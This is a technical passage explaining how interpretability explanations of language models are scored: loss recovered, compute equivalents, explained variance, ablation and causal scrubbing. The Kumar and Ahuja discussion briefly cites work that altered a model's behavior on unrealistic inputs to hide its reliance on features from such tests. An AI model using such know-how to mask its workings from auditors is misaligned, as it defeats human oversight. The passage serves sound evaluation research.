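With a floor of 2 nats and an α of 0.13, values picked to match the middle of the table, a replaced loss of 2.94 gives (0.71/0.94)^7.7, or about 12% of the compute. A replaced loss of 2.84 gives 27%. The match is poorer at the ends of the table, where the formula gives 6% for a loss of 3.02 but the researchers measured 8%. The large exponent makes the measure very sensitive. If the part of the loss above the floor grows by a third, the compute falls by seven eighths.

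Because of this sensitivity, small errors in measuring the loss become large errors in the compute share, especially near 100%. The measure also needs a training curve or a family of similar models, and outside researchers often have neither. One respondent to Bushnaq notes that the right scaling curve is hard to find and prefers to report the plain increase in loss. That number requires no baseline or curve, but the same increase is far more serious in a strong model than in a weak one.

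Two models with the same loss can also differ in ability. A model damaged after training may have lost some basic skills and kept some advanced ones, while a model stopped early in training never had the advanced ones. "Equivalent to 11.8% of training" describes only average prediction error. Bushnaq suggests that researchers who build such replacements spend some time talking to the degraded model to find out how it is worse.

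### The GPT-4 figure from 2024

*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) contains the best-known example of the two measures disagreeing. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on activations from a layer five sixths of the way through GPT-4. When they replaced the real activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction, GPT-4's loss matched that of a model trained with about 10% of its pretraining compute. Measured against zero ablation, the same autoencoder recovered 98.2% of the loss. The researchers reported the 98.2% in a footnote and argued for the compute figure, because zeroing the residual stream raises the loss so much that even a very poor explanation scores well.

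At the time, Bushnaq knew of no better reported result and guessed that most sparse autoencoders would recover 1% to 10% of the compute, or less. That was for one autoencoder in one layer. Tracing a computation through a model requires replacing several layers at once, which can do more damage.

Bushnaq and colleagues compare their 8–27% with the 10% for GPT-4 and consider their result favorable, since they replaced every layer of their model except the embeddings. They add that the comparison assumes both models used their training compute about equally efficiently, which may not be true. Their small model was trained on nearly 800 tokens per parameter, while a common rule of thumb for efficient training is about 20. Training for that long flattens the end of the loss curve, so even a small increase in loss corresponds to a large drop in compute, which lowers the small model's score. OpenAI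 has not published the numbers needed for the same check on GPT-4.

The two teams also define the measure differently. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI ask how much compute it would take to train a separate model to the same loss. Bushnaq and colleagues find the point in the original model's training where it had that loss. A model partway through a run is usually worse than one whose training was planned to end there, because developers lower the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) toward the end of a run, which improves the loss. A separate model would therefore probably reach 2.94 nats with less than 11.8% of the compute, and the small model's figures would be lower under OpenAI's definition. One correction pushes up and the other pushes down, both by unknown amounts, so we can't tell from the two results which method explains more.

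### High scores without an explanation

Full recovery by either measure would not show that anyone understands the model. The easiest way to reach 100% is to replace the activations with themselves, and an autoencoder can do nearly the same thing while looking sparse. Gao and colleagues and Karvonen and colleagues both describe an infinitely large autoencoder that uses a single feature at a time. It could give every possible activation its own feature and reconstruct all of them perfectly, like the lookup table that the masks rule out in parameter decomposition. Karvonen and colleagues therefore regard a good trade-off between sparsity and fidelity as necessary but not sufficient.

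They trained over 200 autoencoders of seven designs and found that one design, the Matryoshka autoencoder, did slightly worse than others on the traditional measures but substantially better at keeping separate concepts in separate features. A team choosing by loss recovered alone would not have chosen it. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a similar conflict. For one type of autoencoder, ten times as much randomly chosen training data raised loss recovered from 0.972 to 0.977, while a score for avoiding feature absorption fell from 0.892 to 0.809. Absorption happens when a feature such as "starts with S" fails on some words that start with S because more specific features activate instead, which makes the feature less reliable as a label.

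Researchers can also train for the score directly. In the decomposition of the four-layer model, the tests in the table that keep only the important subcomponents were not part of the training objective. Bushnaq and colleagues report that adding two of these tests to the objective makes almost perfect reconstruction easy, but the decomposition doesn't capture any more of what the model computes. For instance, the network that rates importance could learn to encode information about the right answer in its choice of which subcomponents to keep. Their 11.8% is informative partly because they did not optimize for it, and anyone comparing it with another team's figure needs to know whether that team optimized for theirs.

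The share recovered also depends on how several replacements run together. *ReSAE* (2026) tested replacements at four layers of the language model Pythia-1.4B. The best replacement raised the loss from 2.260 to 2.398 nats, so it recovered about 98% of the loss measured against uniform guessing. For that result, each autoencoder received the activations of the undamaged model. The task is harder when the replacements run one after another, because each later one receives activations that the earlier ones have altered. An explanation meant to stand in for the whole model has to pass this harder test, because no undamaged model is left to supply the inputs.

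### The argument that 99% is needed

In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* (Greenblatt, Nanda and colleagues, December 2023), the participants debated how much of the loss an explanation has to recover before the
result bears on safety. Ryan Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris were the skeptics. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, defended the field, and Oliver Habryka moderated.

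Skeptics argue that an explanation of GPT-4 could get a high score by covering only what GPT-2 small can also do, and so explain none of what makes GPT-4 more capable or more dangerous. GPT-2 small, a model from 2019, writes fluent sentences and can do little else, yet its loss is already most of the way from the mean-ablation loss to GPT-4's. As an invented example, suppose the loss is 10 nats under mean ablation, 3 for the small model, and 2 for the large one. The small model then "recovers" 87.5% of the large model's loss, and an explanation that scores below that may cover only grammar and common phrases.

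The threshold rises as the comparison models improve. In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, the skeptical side estimates that recovering less than 98% of the loss, measured from a unigram or bigram baseline (one that uses at most the previous token), would reduce GPT-4 to the level of GPT-3.5. Greenblatt estimates that an explanation of a large model needs to recover about 99%. Both numbers were back-of-the-envelope estimates, and the 98% came with a note that it needed checking. But the reasoning doesn't depend on the exact value. Only the part of the score above what a weaker, harmless model can already reach can be evidence about the stronger model's distinctive abilities.

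Nanda asked whether reporting the share of the difference between GPT-2 and GPT-4 instead would help. The answer was that this only rescales the same measure and leaves open how high the new number has to be. That is correct, but the rescaled number is harder to misread, as the drop from 97% to 26% in the baseline table shows. The skeptics preferred to place the absolute loss on a training-compute curve, as OpenAI's researchers did with GPT-4 six months later.

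Nanda called the point about GPT-3.5 compelling but had two replies. One was that much of the difference that matters for safety comes from a few crucial places where GPT-4 is right and GPT-3.5 is wrong, rather than from GPT-4 being slightly better everywhere. He cited research suggesting that larger models differ from smaller ones mainly in having more tokens with a loss near zero, though that work used much smaller models than GPT-3.5.

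If he is right, an explanation with a mediocre average could still cover those crucial places, but it could also miss all of them. Suppose the stronger model's advantage is 3 nats on 1% of tokens and nothing elsewhere, which averages 0.03 nats per token. If the gap to the baseline is 8 nats, an explanation that misses the entire advantage still scores 99.6%. Nanda's reply therefore equally weakens the case for treating 99% as a requirement and the case for treating it as a guarantee. He was pessimistic about ruling out deception by listing all of a model's features, which he thought would take something like 99.9%.

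His other reply was that ablation itself does damage. Replacing a component's output with an average can change the overall size of the activations, which later layers rescale. One head may normally cancel part of another's output, so removing the first leaves the second's output too strong. Some of the lost performance would then come from the ablation itself rather than from a mechanism the explanation missed. One of the skeptics asked why anyone should assume this instead of concluding that the explanation is wrong in some important way. This skeptic was open, in theory, to retraining the rest of the model around the explanation so that it could adapt to harmless changes. But the retrained parts may learn to supply what the explanation lacks.

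The explanations available in 2023 fell far short of both thresholds. Nanda's best example was a head in GPT-2 small that lowers the probability of repeating certain earlier words. A broad description of what the head does recovered 77% of the loss attributable to it, and a more specific description recovered 30–40%. In the comments, the researcher John Wentworth proposed continuing to explain the remainder until reaching 99%. Rohin Shah replied that, with existing methods, this would mean including a large fraction of the model, and the explanation would no longer be simple. He doubted that better methods would change this because he suspected that models really are that messy. However, he was not convinced that interpretability needs 99% to be useful.

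One proposal from the debate avoids the floor problem by changing the task. Researchers would pick a task that small models cannot do, such as answering hard multiple-choice questions. They would then test whether a small part of the large model preserves 80% of its advantage over the small one. Knowledge of grammar and common words would not raise the score on such a test. The skeptics gave a similar example with programming problems, on which they put GPT-4 at 50% and GPT-3.5 at 20%. An explanation that reached 40% would have to contain something that GPT-3.5 lacks. They thought reaching 40% would be about as hard as getting above 98% on ordinary text, because solving such problems uses so much of the model.

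## How to measure explained variance, and what it leaves out

Explained variance is the share of the variation in a model's activations that a reconstruction reproduces. It is quicker to calculate than loss recovered because researchers only compare activations with their reconstructions at one layer, without running the rest of the model. But later layers may depend on a direction in which the activations hardly vary, so a reconstruction can explain almost all the variance and still fail to preserve the model's behavior. Researchers also define explained variance in more than one way, and the results on the same data can differ by tens of percentage points.

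### From an activation to a percentage

A sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation vector x in two steps. Its encoder computes a strength z for each feature in the dictionary and sets most of the strengths to zero. Its decoder multiplies each feature's direction d by its strength and adds up the results:

x̂ = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …

Here x̂ is the reconstruction and b is a constant vector. Suppose b is zero and only one feature is active, with direction (0.6, 0.8) and strength 5, so the reconstruction is (3, 4). If the real activation is (3.1, 4.2), the error is (0.1, 0.2), and its squared length is 0.1² + 0.2² = 0.05. Developers train the autoencoder to make this squared error small on average while using few features at a time.

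The usual formula, given by Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, compares the error with the variance of the activations:

explained variance = 1 − (average of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (average of ‖x − x̄‖²)

where x̄ is the average activation and ‖ ‖² is a squared length. A reconstruction that always returns the average activation scores 0%, a perfect one scores 100%, and one that does worse than the average scores below zero.

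### Two definitions that disagree

This formula divides one average by another. Some software instead divides each sample's error by its variance (its squared distance from the mean) and then averages the ratios. Suppose an autoencoder has an error of 1 on a sample with a variance of 100, and an error of 0.9 on a sample with a variance of 1.

| Definition | Calculation | Unexplained | Explained |
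|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio of sums | (1 + 0.9) / (100 + 1) | 1.9% | 98.1% |
| Mean of ratios | (1/100 + 0.9/1) / 2 | 45.5% | 54.5% |

The ratio of sums is the standard statistical definition, but it mostly reflects the samples farthest from the mean. The mean of ratios weights every sample equally, so the near-failure on the smaller sample shows up. However, it isn't a fraction of the total variance, and one sample very close to the mean can dominate the result because its denominator is almost zero.

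Stefan Heimersheim, an interpretability researcher at Apollo Research, compared autoencoders for the small model Pythia-70M with plain clustering. Clustering sorts activations into a fixed number of groups and replaces each activation with a single vector for its group, much like an autoencoder that uses one feature at a time. He first calculated explained variance for clustering as a ratio of sums, but took the autoencoder scores from SAEBench, which averaged ratios. Clustering seemed to explain up to 90% of the variance, and only autoencoders with more than 100 active features matched it. When he used the same definition for both, clustering explained 72–87%, while the better autoencoders often exceeded 90%.

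He found the two definitions roughly proportional across autoencoders at a given layer, so people can use either to rank autoencoders at that layer if everyone uses the same one. The proportion differed between layers. As a useful reference point, the corrected result also shows that a method that doesn't break activations into combinations of features can explain more than 70% of the variance in those layers.

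### Why variance is not behavior

Suppose an activation consists of two independent numbers, x with variance 99 and y with variance 1, and the model's output depends only on y. A reconstruction that copies x perfectly and replaces y with its average explains 99/100 = 99% of the variance, but it preserves none of the behavior because the output is now the same for every input. A reconstruction that copies y and replaces x with its average explains 1% of the variance and preserves all of the behavior.

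Real models have activations nearly as lopsided as this. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) found that a single direction accounts for 70% to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of ten language models. The cause is massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few dimensions at a few token positions. They help create attention sinks, tokens that attract attention largely regardless of their meaning.

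Autoencoders reproduce this dominant direction almost perfectly, so nearly all of their error lies elsewhere. If w is the dominant direction's share of the variance, then

unexplained share outside the direction ≈ total unexplained share / (1 − w)

For example, if the dominant direction holds w = 99% of the total variance and an autoencoder leaves 0.2% of the total unexplained, it leaves about 0.2% / 0.01 = 20% of the remaining variance unexplained. The autoencoders that Delisle and Tan trained on Qwen-2.5-7B explain 99.96% of the total variance but leave 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained, about 890 times the reported error.

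The dominant direction affects the model's predictions, unlike the high-variance number in the invented example. Delisle and Tan took 141 features of the Qwen autoencoder that partly point along this direction. Removing only that part of their contribution raised the loss by 6.1 nats. But massive activations can be mostly the same whatever the input, so reproducing them is little evidence that an autoencoder has captured how the model processes a particular text.

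The size of the problem depends on how developers prepare the activations. For OpenAI's GPT-2 dictionaries, the unexplained share outside the dominant direction is almost the same as the total unexplained share, because OpenAI rescales each activation first. On the original scale, it is 10.9 times the total for the same dictionary. For a released set of Qwen dictionaries, the typical ratio is about 99, but it fell to about 1.03 when Delisle and Tan excluded the roughly 0.8% of activations with extreme sizes.

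### What is in the reconstruction error

In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) found that an autoencoder's error is not pure noise but has a good deal of structure. They fitted a matrix that predicts the error vector from the original activation, and called the part it predicts linear error and the rest nonlinear error. For instance, an autoencoder that always returned 90% of the activation would have purely linear error, since the error would be a tenth of the input. The linear error they found included more than this kind of shrinkage.

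The matrix predicted between 15% and 72% of the variation in the error, depending on the autoencoder. The size of the error was even more predictable, and larger autoencoders mostly had high error on the same tokens as smaller ones. In the middle layers studied, larger autoencoders with the same number of active features had less linear error but about as much nonlinear error. If that trend continues, making autoencoders larger will never remove all of the error.

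Engels and colleagues measured the effect on loss by adding one part of the error back to the reconstruction at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. Each part restored performance roughly in proportion to its size. This is the best evidence here that explained variance can track behavior, at least on average, but the conditions were favorable. The team left out the first 200 tokens of each text, which removed the massive activations that often occur at the start. Gemma 2 9B's main direction is also the least dominant among the ten models that Delisle and Tan later tested.

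Two errors of the same size, and therefore the same explained variance, can have very different effects on a model's output. In 2024, Wes Gurnee replaced activations in GPT-2 small with their autoencoder reconstructions, and separately moved the activations the same distance in random directions. The reconstructions changed the model's predictions roughly two to four and a half times as much, which suggested that autoencoder errors are unusually harmful. Engels and colleagues report that the difference disappeared in follow-up work that used a more realistic comparison, moving each activation along the difference between two real activations. Random directions are probably too easy a test, because they point mostly where real activations rarely vary and may have little effect on later layers. Gurnee's result is therefore no longer good evidence that autoencoders make especially bad errors.

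### Trained autoencoders against random ones

A high score could also come from a very large dictionary rather than from finding the features that the model uses. Korznikov and colleagues first tested this on artificial data, using vectors of 100 numbers generated from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time. They gave each autoencoder the correct dictionary size and number of active features. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, all four autoencoder designs explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true features, almost all common ones. The best design recovered 43%.

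They then trained autoencoders on real activations while holding some weights at or near their random starting values. In the frozen-decoder version, the feature directions stay random, and training can change only which inputs activate each feature. In the frozen-encoder version, random weights largely determine which inputs activate a feature, and training sets its threshold and direction. The soft-frozen version lets training change each direction but keeps its cosine similarity to its random starting point at 0.8 or higher.

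The table gives their results for one design at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 73,728 features and about 160 active at a time. Probing accuracy measures how well a single feature identifies a concept, such as the language of a text. Guessing gives 0.50. The editing score measures whether changing features can alter one fact about a subject, such as which country a city is in, without altering others.

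| Version | Explained variance | Probing accuracy | Editing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 85.2% | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 78.5% | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 57.0% | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 47.5% | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The trained and soft-frozen autoencoders scored almost the same on automatic labelling. A language model wrote a description of each feature, and another used the description to predict which texts would activate the feature. The average accuracy was 0.90 for the trained autoencoder and 0.88 for the soft-frozen one.

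Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the usual tests can't show whether an autoencoder has found meaningful features. The artificial data support this well. The comparison on real activations is weaker evidence because the soft-frozen version isn't very random. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to a meaningful direction at right angles to that starting point. Two random directions in a space of 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02, so the soft-frozen version can still learn a lot.

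Explained variance also separates the versions more clearly than it appears to when summarized as "85% against 79%". The soft-frozen autoencoder leaves 21.5% of the variance unexplained, about 45% more than the trained one's 14.8%, and the frozen decoder leaves almost three times as much as the trained one. Across two models and three layers, the trained versions had significantly higher explained variance in all 30 comparisons, but significantly higher probing accuracy in only 21 and higher editing scores in 20. Some advantage in explained variance is expected, because the autoencoders were trained to maximize something close to it.

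In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues randomized the language model instead of the autoencoder. Autoencoders trained on randomized models often got reconstruction and labelling scores similar to those for trained models. A random model has learned nothing, but its activations still depend on the input text, so an autoencoder can pick up patterns in the text. A commenter in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* says several interpretability researchers think the result is valid but partly due to the automatic labelling method.

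Learned features also appear to differ from random ones in a way explained variance cannot detect. Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, took the 16 most active features at a point in a text, removed various subsets of them, and measured how the output changed. They then predicted those changes by adding up a separate effect for each feature. As a control, they replaced the 16 contributions with random mixtures that had the same total, so the reconstruction and its explained variance stayed the same. On subject–verb agreement in Mistral-7B, the sum left 2.2% of the variation in the output unexplained with the learned features and 12.0% with the mixtures. The learned features did better in all 18 combinations of model and task. When Ma and colleagues compared six matched autoencoders, explained variance was a poor guide to how well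 such sums predicted behavior.

### What to report with the score

Explained variance is most useful for comparing dictionaries trained on the same layer of the same model. The comparison should use the same texts, the same definition of explained variance and the same number of active features, since allowing more active features usually raises the score. Scores from different layers are much harder to compare. In Pythia-1.4B, Delisle and Tan found that the dominant direction held 93–94% of the variance at two earlier layers but only 11% at the last.

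Even on a single layer, the dictionary with the highest total explained variance can be the wrong one to choose. Delisle and Tan trained one autoencoder on Qwen activations after whitening, which rescales the directions to make their variances more nearly equal. Its error outside the dominant direction was 39% lower than the standard autoencoder's, but its total error was 2.4 times as high. They got a similar improvement outside the dominant direction, without the higher total error, by removing that direction before training and adding it back afterwards.

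A developer should therefore report explained variance both in total and outside the dominant direction, and list any tokens left out of the average. Korznikov and colleagues recommend training the three frozen versions on the same data and reporting the gap on each measure, with several random starting points where possible. The comparison makes it clearer how much of a score comes from training rather than from having tens of thousands of directions to choose from.

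Repeated training runs also show whether the features are stable. In a small transformer trained on modular arithmetic, *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* reports that reconstruction error stopped improving after about 20 passes through the data, while the features found in different runs kept becoming more similar for over 1,000. An autoencoder can therefore reach its final explained variance long before its features are reproducible. In GPT-2, Delisle and Tan found that about 47 of the 50 features whose removal did the most damage had no close match in another run. When they removed the dominant direction before training, most of the top 50 had one.

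Other benchmark scores can supplement explained variance, but they need checking too. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin tested the quality measures in SAEBench and concluded that two should not be used at their standard settings. The most direct supplement is the increase in loss when the reconstruction replaces the original activations. If the claim is about a particular decision, such as whether the model refuses a request, the developer should also report how often that replacement changes the decision.

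## How to test an explanation by removing parts of the model

Researchers can use ablation, which means removing parts of a model, to test whether the model relies on the parts someone has explained. The result depends heavily on what replaces a removed part and on which parts they remove together. In the four-layer model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed, weakening the supposedly unimportant pieces at random raised the loss by 0.13 nats, but a deliberately chosen combination of removals made the model's predictions far worse than random guessing.

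### Keeping the explained part, or removing it

Researchers test whether an explained part of a model is sufficient by ablating everything else and checking whether the part still reproduces the behavior. To test whether it is necessary, they ablate only that part and check whether the behavior fails.

Many of these tests use a task known as indirect object identification. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", the model should continue with "Mary". Researchers measure the margin by which it scores "Mary" above "John". Suppose the margin is 4 in the intact model and 0 when they ablate every attention head. It is 3 when they keep only a circuit of ten heads, and 2.5 when they remove only those ten. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, score such results with two formulas:

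faithfulness = (margin with only the circuit − margin with all heads ablated) / (original margin − margin with all heads ablated)

kill = (original margin − margin without the circuit) / (original margin − margin with all heads ablated)

Here the faithfulness is 3/4 = 75% and the kill score is 1.5/4 = 37.5%. The circuit can do most of the task, but the model keeps more than half of its margin when the circuit is removed, because other heads already do the same work or take over. Someone who wants to disable a behavior by removing a circuit should therefore look at the kill score, even if the faithfulness is high.

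A high kill score can also mislead, because removing something that every task needs will break the intended task too. Vaidyanathan and colleagues check for this by subtracting the average damage that the same removal does to other tasks. One popular method estimates importance from gradients. In Qwen3-1.7B, removing the heads it picked hurt the intended task about as much as removing the strongest methods' picks on four of five tasks. On three tasks, though, removing its picks hurt the other tasks more, on average, than the intended one.

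### What to put in place of a removed part

The later layers of a network need some input from every component, so researchers have to replace a removed output with something.

| Replacement | What the component outputs instead | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 on every input | The model may never produce a value near 0 there |
| Mean | Its average over many inputs | The average may not match any real input |
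| Resampled | Its output on a randomly chosen input | Later layers receive false information |
| Counterfactual | Its output on a matched input that differs in one relevant detail | Whatever the two inputs share stays in place |
| Optimal | The constant that does the least damage | A component that matters on few inputs looks unimportant |

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish deletion, the loss of information that the component carried about the input, from spoofing, the insertion of wrong information. Suppose a component outputs 10 on French text and 12 on English text. Setting it to 11 deletes the information about language. Setting it to 10 on an English text makes later layers treat the text as French, and setting it to 0 gives them a value that did not occur in training. To find out how much the component's information matters, a researcher should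 measure only the damage from deletion.

Li and Janson therefore propose optimal ablation, which replaces a component's output with the constant that keeps the model's predictions closest to the original ones, averaged over the task. They search for this constant by gradient descent, starting from the component's mean. No other replacement that ignores the input can do less damage on average, because a random replacement is a mixture of constants. If three constants would do damage of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, choosing among them at random does 0.5 on average. The best constant deletes the same information but does only 0.2, so the other 0.3 must come from spoofing.

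They compared the methods on every attention head and MLP in GPT-2 small, using the task with Mary and John. For the median component, optimal ablation did 11.1% as much damage as zeroing the output, 17.7% as much as resampling it, and 33.0% as much as replacing it with its mean. About nine tenths of the typical effect of zeroing therefore came from using zero as the replacement value. Papers that measure a component's importance by zero ablation may be overstating it ninefold.

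The method can understate the importance of parts that rarely matter, because it chooses the constant that works best on average. In the invented request filter, a weight of −40 acts only on a code phrase, so the best constant for its contribution is probably its usual value of 0. Using that constant changes 4 decisions in 10,000, which makes the weight look almost irrelevant. The fitted constants can also help with whatever is common to the whole task, such as a preference for the most frequent answer. When researchers fit thousands of constants at once, this could make a circuit look better than it is.

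Counterfactual replacement avoids much of the spoofing because the matched input is similar to the original. But the choice of that input largely defines the task, as Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) note in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods. If the matched sentence swaps in a random name, the test measures how the model prefers the right name to a random one. The ablated heads still carry everything the two sentences have in common, including the fact that a name should come next. A circuit that passes therefore explains the choice between names, but may not explain why the model predicts a name at all.

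Kumar and Ahuja, in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, reject deletion tests for image classifiers. They argue that setting activations to zero may not remove a concept cleanly, and that altered activations can be unlike any the model normally produces, so its response to them may be poor evidence of its normal behavior. They also cite work in which researchers modified a model's behavior on such unrealistic inputs to hide its dependence on features it should not use. They instead compute the output directly from the explanation, as a weighted sum of concepts, and compare it with the model's output. This avoids unrealistic activations, but they apply it only to a classifier's final layer, where the real computation is also a weighted sum. For earlier layers, ablation is still the more practical test.

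### Causal scrubbing

Ablating a component shows whether it matters, but not whether someone has described it correctly. *Causal scrubbing*, a method from Redwood Research, tests the description. Researchers use a hypothesis about the model to list the activations they should be able to swap for activations from other inputs without changing the model's behavior. They then make the swaps and check whether the behavior changes.

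Suppose a model classifies film reviews, and researchers think that one head records whether a review contains a negation and that the other heads in its layer are irrelevant. For a review that contains a negation, they would proceed as follows:

1. Replace the head's output with its output on another randomly chosen review that also contains a negation.
2. Replace the outputs of the other heads with their outputs on any randomly chosen review.
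3. Run the remaining layers and record the loss.
4. Repeat this for many reviews, with and without negations, and compare the average loss with the original.

If the head also tracks the review's length, the first step gives later layers the wrong length, and the loss rises if they use it. An ordinary ablation of the head would not show that the description was incomplete. However, the test covers only the listed swaps, and its score depends on the baseline, as any measure of loss recovered does.

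### Backups and cancellation

Interactions between components can make both single and joint removals misleading. The table shows an invented score for two pairs of components. In the backup pair, either component can supply the whole score of 4 if the other is missing. In the cancelling pair, one component adds 5 and the other subtracts 5, while the rest of the model contributes 2.

| What the researchers remove | Score with the backup pair | Score with the cancelling pair |
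|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 2 |
| The first component | 4 | −3 |
| The second component | 4 | 7 |
| Both | 0 | 2 |

A researcher who removes one component at a time would conclude that neither member of the backup pair matters, although the task fails when both are removed. Removing all the supposedly unimportant components at once would instead suggest that the cancelling pair doesn't matter. But if the model refuses a request when the score is positive, removing only the first component of that pair turns a refusal into compliance. An explanation that omits the pair is also likely to fail on any input where only one of the two is active.

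In GPT-2 small, heads called name movers copy the right name to the output in the task with Mary and John, and backup heads take over when researchers ablate the name movers. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that removing the main name movers lowered the margin by 0.14, while removing the backups lowered it by 0.74, which made the backups look about five times as important. The researchers then averaged over removals of different sets of heads, while holding some later heads at their original values so that those later heads could not compensate. This reversed the order, with 1.16 for the main heads and 0.60 for the backups.

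Such compensation is common but incomplete. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* reports it across ordinary training text, even when researchers ablate a single head, and describes it as noisy. Possibly 30% of the repair comes from normalization, which rescales activations to a standard size. If removing a head makes the activations smaller overall, the rescaling amplifies whatever is left, so this part of the repair doesn't require a dedicated backup.

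Removing one component at a time sometimes works well despite interactions. On average over 15 combinations of model and task, Vaidyanathan and colleagues' interaction-aware method had a kill score of 0.65 at its default settings, and exact removal of one head at a time had 0.64. Holding later heads fixed made the results worse on GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B. Single removals also work well in an example from Bushnaq and colleagues' parameter decomposition. Their model gave a closing angle bracket a probability of 0.547 after the text "<u, v". Removing one of two subcomponents (simple pieces of a weight matrix) lowered this to 0.158, removing the other lowered it to 0.243, and removing both lowered it to 0.046. In log-odds, the scale on which independent evidence adds up, the single removals caused drops of 1.86 and 1.32, which sum to 3.18. The joint removal caused a drop of 3.22, so the two subcomponents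 neither compensate for each other nor cancel.

Causal scrubbing can miss components that cancel each other out, depending on how researchers choose the replacements. *Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* took all the replacements for a tested input from one other input. Two components that always cancel would still cancel under this method, because both outputs come from the same text. Drawing the two outputs from different texts would reveal the cancellation.

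### Why every combination should be removable

Removing each part alone and then all of them together would catch both invented pairs, but larger groups can interact in more complicated ways. This is one reason Bushnaq and colleagues' masks enforce the rule that unimportant subcomponents can be kept or removed in any combination. Under this rule, both members of a cancelling pair count as important, since removing either one alone changes the output.

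The rule matters mainly because it lets researchers combine explanations. Suppose one set of subcomponents explains the model's output on a piece of Python code, and another set explains its output on a legal contract. If the rule holds, a model containing both sets should work on both texts. Researchers could then merge explanations of single texts into an account of a whole subject, and eventually of the model. Without the rule, the subcomponents that explain the contract might disrupt the model's output on the Python code, and even many correct explanations of single texts might not combine into a larger one.

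There are too many combinations to test them all. About 205 of the 9,972 subcomponents are in use at a typical token position, and the number of ways to remove the others has more than 2,900 digits, even before counting partial removals. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore use the same two approximations as in training. They try random strengths, and they use gradient ascent to search for the most damaging ones. At each step of the search, they calculate how a small change in each strength would affect the output, then adjust all the strengths in the direction that increases the damage.

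Random strengths are a much weaker test than strengths chosen by an adversary, because their effects tend to average out. Suppose 100 unimportant parts each move a score by 0.1, half up and half down, so they cancel. Random strengths between 0 and 1 typically move the score by about 0.3. An adversary who removes the 50 parts that push the score up moves it by 5.

The measure of damage is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original model:

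divergence = sum over possible next tokens of p · ln(p/q)

where p is the original model's probability for a token and q is the altered model's. It is 0 if the two models agree exactly. Bushnaq and colleagues ran the search on 128 passages of 512 tokens, looking for a single set of adversarial values to apply across all the passages.

| Search steps | Divergence (nats per token) |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
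| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

At a divergence of 0.83 nats, the altered model gives the tokens the original predicts probabilities that are lower by a factor of about 2.3, on geometric average. Its text still makes some sense. At 3.84 nats, the factor is about 46. Guessing uniformly over the vocabulary would give a divergence of at most 10.8 nats, so after 160 steps the altered model is assigning high probability to wrong tokens. All of this degradation comes from weakening or removing pieces that the method rated as wholly or partly unimportant.

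Bushnaq and colleagues want a more robust decomposition and expect that better search methods could produce one, but they don't want complete robustness. A network that packs many mechanisms into few dimensions has small amounts of random interference between them. As in the example with 100 parts, an adversary can make many tiny effects add up in a way they never do in normal use. Ruling that out completely could require listing all of those parts as important, and the explanation would no longer be short. They suggest requiring robustness to the removals someone would realistically make when studying or editing the model, on the texts they would realistically use.

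That is a sensible standard for editing a model. The 40.2 shows that the unimportant subcomponents can change what the model does, but it isn't evidence that some prompt would wreck the output, because a user can't remove subcomponents by typing a prompt. Bushnaq and colleagues don't know how much robustness is enough to combine explanations, so it's unclear whether this decomposition can serve the rule's purpose.

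### Early results for single attention heads

Some of the best-known scores for how well an explanation replaces a component come from 2023 and are for single attention heads. They measure how much loss the explanation recovers relative to a baseline where the head's output is set to its mean.

In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, the participants estimated that code performing strict induction would recover only about 10–20% of an induction head's effect, and one of them said this agreed with causal scrubbing results. Such code only finds the current token's last occurrence and predicts the token that followed it. Real heads also match longer sequences, choose between several earlier continuations, and handle words that the tokenizer splits in different ways. The label "induction head" is useful for finding these heads in many models, but strict induction accounts for a minority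 of their effect on the loss.

Neel Nanda's example from the same debate, the head in GPT-2 small that discourages repetition, did better. Its behavior is called copy suppression because the head attends to a word that the model is about to repeat and lowers that word's probability. The researchers got the 77% figure by restricting the head to this behavior. For the 30–40% figure, they also restricted the information the head uses to decide where to attend, keeping only the part they thought was relevant. They had found what the head mostly does but were missing much of how it decides where to attend.

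Nanda, who supervised the work, recalled that the researchers also looked at random examples from the 5% of cases where the head helped most, after automatically filtering out copy suppression. Most of what remained was copy suppression that the filter had missed, for example because a word with no space before it was split differently. This supports the broad description better than the 77% does alone, since some of the missing 23% may come from the test's narrow rules, but it doesn't help with the stricter figure.

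### How the MIB benchmark scores circuits

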